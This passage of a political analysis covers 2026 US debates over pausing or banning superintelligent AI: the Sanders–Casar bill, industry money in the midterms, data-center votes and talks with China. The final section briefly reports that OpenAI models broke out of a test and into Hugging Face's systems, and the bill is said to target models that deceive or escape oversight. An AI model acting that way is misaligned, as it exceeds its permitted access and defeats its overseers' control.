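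When Sanders and Casar released their bill on 23 September, some current employees of AI companies went further than their employers and endorsed it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

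Insiders know more than outside campaigners about what the systems can do, and an engineer who says publicly that his own work may end in disaster has little to gain. Executives' motives are harder to judge, because a rule that slows everyone protects the companies already in front. Trump argued the opposite, asking on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He seems to have meant that no sensible person would believe them.

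Casar used the executives' warnings, but at a Politico event the day after the assembly, he rejected relying only on auditors paid by the companies. He wanted a federal agency like those that had overseen nuclear technology, and sworn testimony from the chief executives about safety incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. His call for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself drew immediate criticism from the industry, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before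 passing each threshold.

Anthropic chose the length of its pause itself, and six weeks is about a quarter of what the 2023 open letter asked for. Altman and Brockman's plan differs more fundamentally from what the campaigners want, because under it a careful company would still eventually reach superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that OpenAI would raise the limit as safety techniques improved, whereas Sanders would prohibit superintelligence for good.

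### Churches, parents and unions

Religious leaders have taken up AI but have not agreed on one demand. The Vatican's doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*, of January 2025, deals with human dignity, work, truth and autonomous weapons. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, said he had chosen his name partly because AI posed a new challenge to labor, as industry had in Leo XIII's time. These are mainly arguments about how people should use AI. Two American evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, came closer to the campaign against superintelligence when they wrote to Trump the same month. They favored rapid work on tools to cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knew how to control. The letter was friendly to Trump and gave conservative Christians a way to oppose superintelligence without opposing the AI industry.

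Parents' groups first organized over harm that had already happened. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified to a Senate subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, soon introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. A year later, the two senators were jointly pressing for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

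Child-safety groups also helped defend the states' power to regulate AI. In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise, then turned against it, saying it would not protect children. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also claims credit for stopping the proposal. The vote was a clear victory for the groups opposing the industry that year. It did not slow any company's research, but without it the later state laws on advanced AI might have been unenforceable.

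Unions mostly bargain over how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won contract terms that kept studios from using AI to deny them credit or pay. A pause on training more powerful systems would give other workers time, but it wouldn't stop employers from replacing them with existing systems. Some unions also gain from the AI boom because their members, such as electricians, build data centers. The AFL-CIO represents both workers whom AI could replace and workers who build data centers, which makes it an awkward ally for a campaign to halt AI development.

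These groups differ from the campaigners for a pause in practice as well as in philosophy, because a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose between their aims. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters when he presented his bill, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). That would reassure most users, but not a parent who blames ChatGPT for what happened to a child. A law that kept chatbots from flirting with teenagers, meanwhile, would leave the companies free to train whatever they liked.

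### Opposition to data centers

Residents who oppose data centers have a simpler target. A town or county can refuse a permit, and campaigners can see whether it did. In March 2026, Sanders and other lawmakers tried to carry this opposition into national politics with a bill to stop new data centers until the government had met certain conditions. The sponsors' outline, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), lists federal approval of AI products before release, policies against job losses, a share of the companies' wealth for the public, and no increase in household electricity bills. The bill combined almost every complaint about AI, so a resident who cared only about her electricity costs would also be supporting the other conditions.

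In November, dozens of communities voted directly on data centers. Most voted against them, but the reported counts differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that data centers lost in 40 of 41 ballot measures. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated report, says 43 cities voted for restrictions. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed. The trackers may have included different kinds of measures or counted before all the results were in. Landes also argues that these results should not be read as votes on research, and the polls on why people object to data centers support this view.

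Candidates still found the subject useful. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and Paige Cognetti, Bob Brooks and Bob Harvie in Pennsylvania won House seats with campaigns against data centers. Members of Congress who owe their seats partly to this issue have a reason to look tough on AI companies, which they could do by voting for restraint or by securing cheaper electricity for their districts.

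### The case against restraint

Opponents of restraint mainly cite competition with China. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", that the United States was ahead, and that he wanted to keep it there. He called warnings that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said the government already had enough authority over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, the country would lose the race to China, which he described as a threat to every American. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, ridiculed the idea that China would hold back because the United States did.

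Casar answered that nobody could win such a race. He added that Chinese companies train their models partly on American ones, so an American pause would slow China as well. If he is right, a short pause would set the United States back less than Trump assumes. The argument weakens as the pause goes on, because Chinese developers would have less to copy but could still do their own research and gain on competitors who had stopped. Amodei, who wanted a slowdown, told CBS News that the hardest question was what to do if China would not honor one. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reports both his remark and Trump's.

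Concern about China is bipartisan. In November 2025 Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called on the Senate to support American "primacy" in AI while restraining China's AI by keeping the most advanced chips from the country, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

The economic argument is that AI will make people richer and healthier, so every year of delay harms people, even if nobody can identify them. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat with industry backing, admitted to concerns about the technology but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Zac Moffatt, a strategist for the industry's largest political network, spoke of an enormous opportunity to keep leading the world while protecting workers and families (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The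 Future’*). Sanders partly concedes the argument by acknowledging AI's value in science and health care. A pause would delay some of those benefits, so the case for his bill depends on the delay being worth it.

Some opponents of restraint fear that it would concentrate power. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that established companies wanted licensing rules to form a government-protected cartel. These opponents think people are safer when many can build and inspect AI systems. On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei and Altman's latest proposals, Amazon released Ergo, a large model that anyone may download and modify. Sanders also fears concentrated power, but he thinks a handful of companies already have too much of it, and he would give a federal department authority over them. Andreessen's argument is stronger against a licensing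 system that the largest companies help to write than against a ban that would stop those companies first.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

Two political networks spent most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Each worked through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The table shows the spending and results that NDTV Profit reported just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

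| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules overriding state laws | Stricter regulation and stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

An independent tracker that Stan cites found lower combined spending on House and Senate seats, at $79 million. Part of the difference may be money spent on other contests, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

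Neither network campaigned for a pause. NDTV Profit calls both unabashed promoters of AI, funded mostly by technology money. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). So the best-funded opponents of light regulation depended heavily on people connected to one of the companies the pause campaigners want to stop. Guardrails Alliance, which promised to oppose industry-backed candidates, had far less money. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, who both lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

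The networks' largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped write New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. The industry's money may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

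His defeat cost the winners future donations. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI employees strongly objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not contribute again. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and AI they had not asked for.

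This retreat makes Leading the Future's record of 41 winners hard to interpret, since many of them held safe seats. Its main gamble in the general election was South Carolina, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night and won both chambers, so Republicans who had supported strict safeguards would probably have lost too.

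White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports a more dramatic failure, in which committees funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But one cryptocurrency committee accounted for $166 million of the $250 million, so most of the money came from cryptocurrency rather than AI.

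Money can also buy a hearing from legislators who don't fully agree with the donor. Leading the Future supported Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wants federal guardrails and says that AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". It also supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he endorsed state regulations that its donors opposed. Neither man looks like a reliable ally, but a network trying to prevent legislation does not need many, because supporters of a bill need both chambers, the president's signature and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, made the last point after the election.

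### Looking for a Borah resolution

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have voted on any measure like Borah's that simply asks the president to negotiate limits on AI with other governments. Members may not even have introduced a stand-alone resolution to that effect, although they introduce thousands of measures and an obscure one could easily go unnoticed.

The nearest equivalent is a clause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the bill would make it United States policy to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The summary names no country and sets no date for talks. Outside the bill, Sanders publicly urged Trump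 in September to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for a pause and a ban, and compared it to the nuclear agreements of the 1980s between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

The rest of the bill is domestic, and very strict. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), it would:

- create a Department of Artificial Intelligence;
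- stop companies from training or modifying any system that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, until the department had its staff and its rules;
- prohibit AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity;
- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

The department's secretary would adjust the computing threshold each year. A company that broke the ban could lose its federal charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Casar said the bill also covered AI that builds AI, and models that deceive people or try to escape oversight.

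A senator who would ask Trump to talk to Xi would therefore also have to vote for the prison terms and a new cabinet department. Sanders and Casar had a reason to combine these measures, since Casar argued that American safeguards would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. A government that asks for mutual limits while its own companies race ahead is not very persuasive. But the combination makes the bill far harder to pass than a simple request for talks. Forkast (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors, though The Standard lists Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, among the members who introduced the House version.

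The Senate sent its version, S. 5493, to the Commerce Committee, and the House sent H.R. 10538 to its oversight committee. Neither has become law, and both expire when the current Congress ends at the start of January. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill then.

Seventeen senators did make a standalone request closer to Borah's, but in a letter. On 23 September, the day before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, they asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China. The text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify that both sides complied. They did not ask for a pause, a cap or a ban. They also wrote of protecting American leadership in AI, which any senator could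 support. Because the request was only a letter, Trump could ignore it without vetoing anything, and the other 83 senators did not have to take a position.

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 490* (2025), a more formal text with nearly the opposite purpose, calls for the United States to achieve and maintain AI "dominance". Coons, Cotton, the Pennsylvania Republican David McCormick and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar submitted it, and it went to the Committee on Foreign Relations, where Borah's first resolution had gone in 1920. Klobuchar later joined John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz of Texas in reviving an AI safety bill. She evidently saw no contradiction between staying ahead in AI and testing it for danger, and most of the public seems to agree.

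Several narrower bills had sponsors from both parties. The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Frontier Act would normally let development continue, so supporting it would be a much smaller step for a Republican than supporting Sanders's bill. A commerce secretary willing to use it could still halt a dangerous project.

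None of these bills passed before the election. The House had four working days left when it returned on 14 September. Johnson would not rush, though another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session on AI. The Democrats were divided between Sanders's ban and milder requirements to test systems and report dangers.

### The president, the states and China

Trump preferred voluntary arrangements. In March the White House asked Congress, in a four-page framework, to limit the states' power to regulate AI. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) described the plan as very hard to pass, even with Republicans in control. An executive order ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. In August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, though industry observers doubted it would have much force. On 29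 September the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies, which they can leave without breaking the law.

Governors and state legislators moved faster than Congress. California and New York already regulated developers of advanced AI, and in September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced his own plan a week later. Both are possible candidates for president in 2028, and the Associated Press described such politicians as rushing to show that they took the issue seriously. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the drafting of state AI laws in California and Colorado, will also enter the House after the November elections. State laws can make a company publish its safety plans or report an accident, but a governor can't negotiate with China, and a company can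 move a training run to another state.

Trump's diplomacy on AI was harder to follow than his domestic policy. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The next day Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments for common safety rules. American officials had just helped host a G20 meeting whose nonbinding principles favored using existing regulators. Yet the same month the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI.

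Few observers had expected much from the summit. Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that a deal between the two countries to slow AI would be "next to impossible" because each treated AI as a core security interest. China's foreign ministry said that fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI, while its commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking technological hegemony. The two governments could hold a dialogue despite these positions because it only obliged them to talk. Sanders was still demanding a pause in December, and there is no sign that the talks had produced limits on either country by then.

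### What the pressure moved

The 17 senators did not prompt the dialogue, because they began their letter by citing press reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI with China. The accounts of that month also do not connect the dialogue to PauseAI, the petitions or any group of voters.

The alarm in Congress had other origins too. The Straits Times traces it to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share software. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days of that disclosure. In one summer, an accident and a few insiders caused the alarm that outside campaigners had failed to cause since 2023. The campaigners may have helped by explaining over those years why such accidents would matter, but nobody has shown that legislators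 were listening.

Public opinion had a clearer effect on the election. The industry's networks avoided close races when AI became unpopular, and in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than industry spending. The losses in November make that a reasonable guess, though he also wants it to be true.

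Sanders drew the same lesson in his Senate speech on 2 December, saying that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI. Ansari wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts is looking forward to the subpoenas. A Democratic majority can issue subpoenas without Trump's signature, but a pause would need his consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
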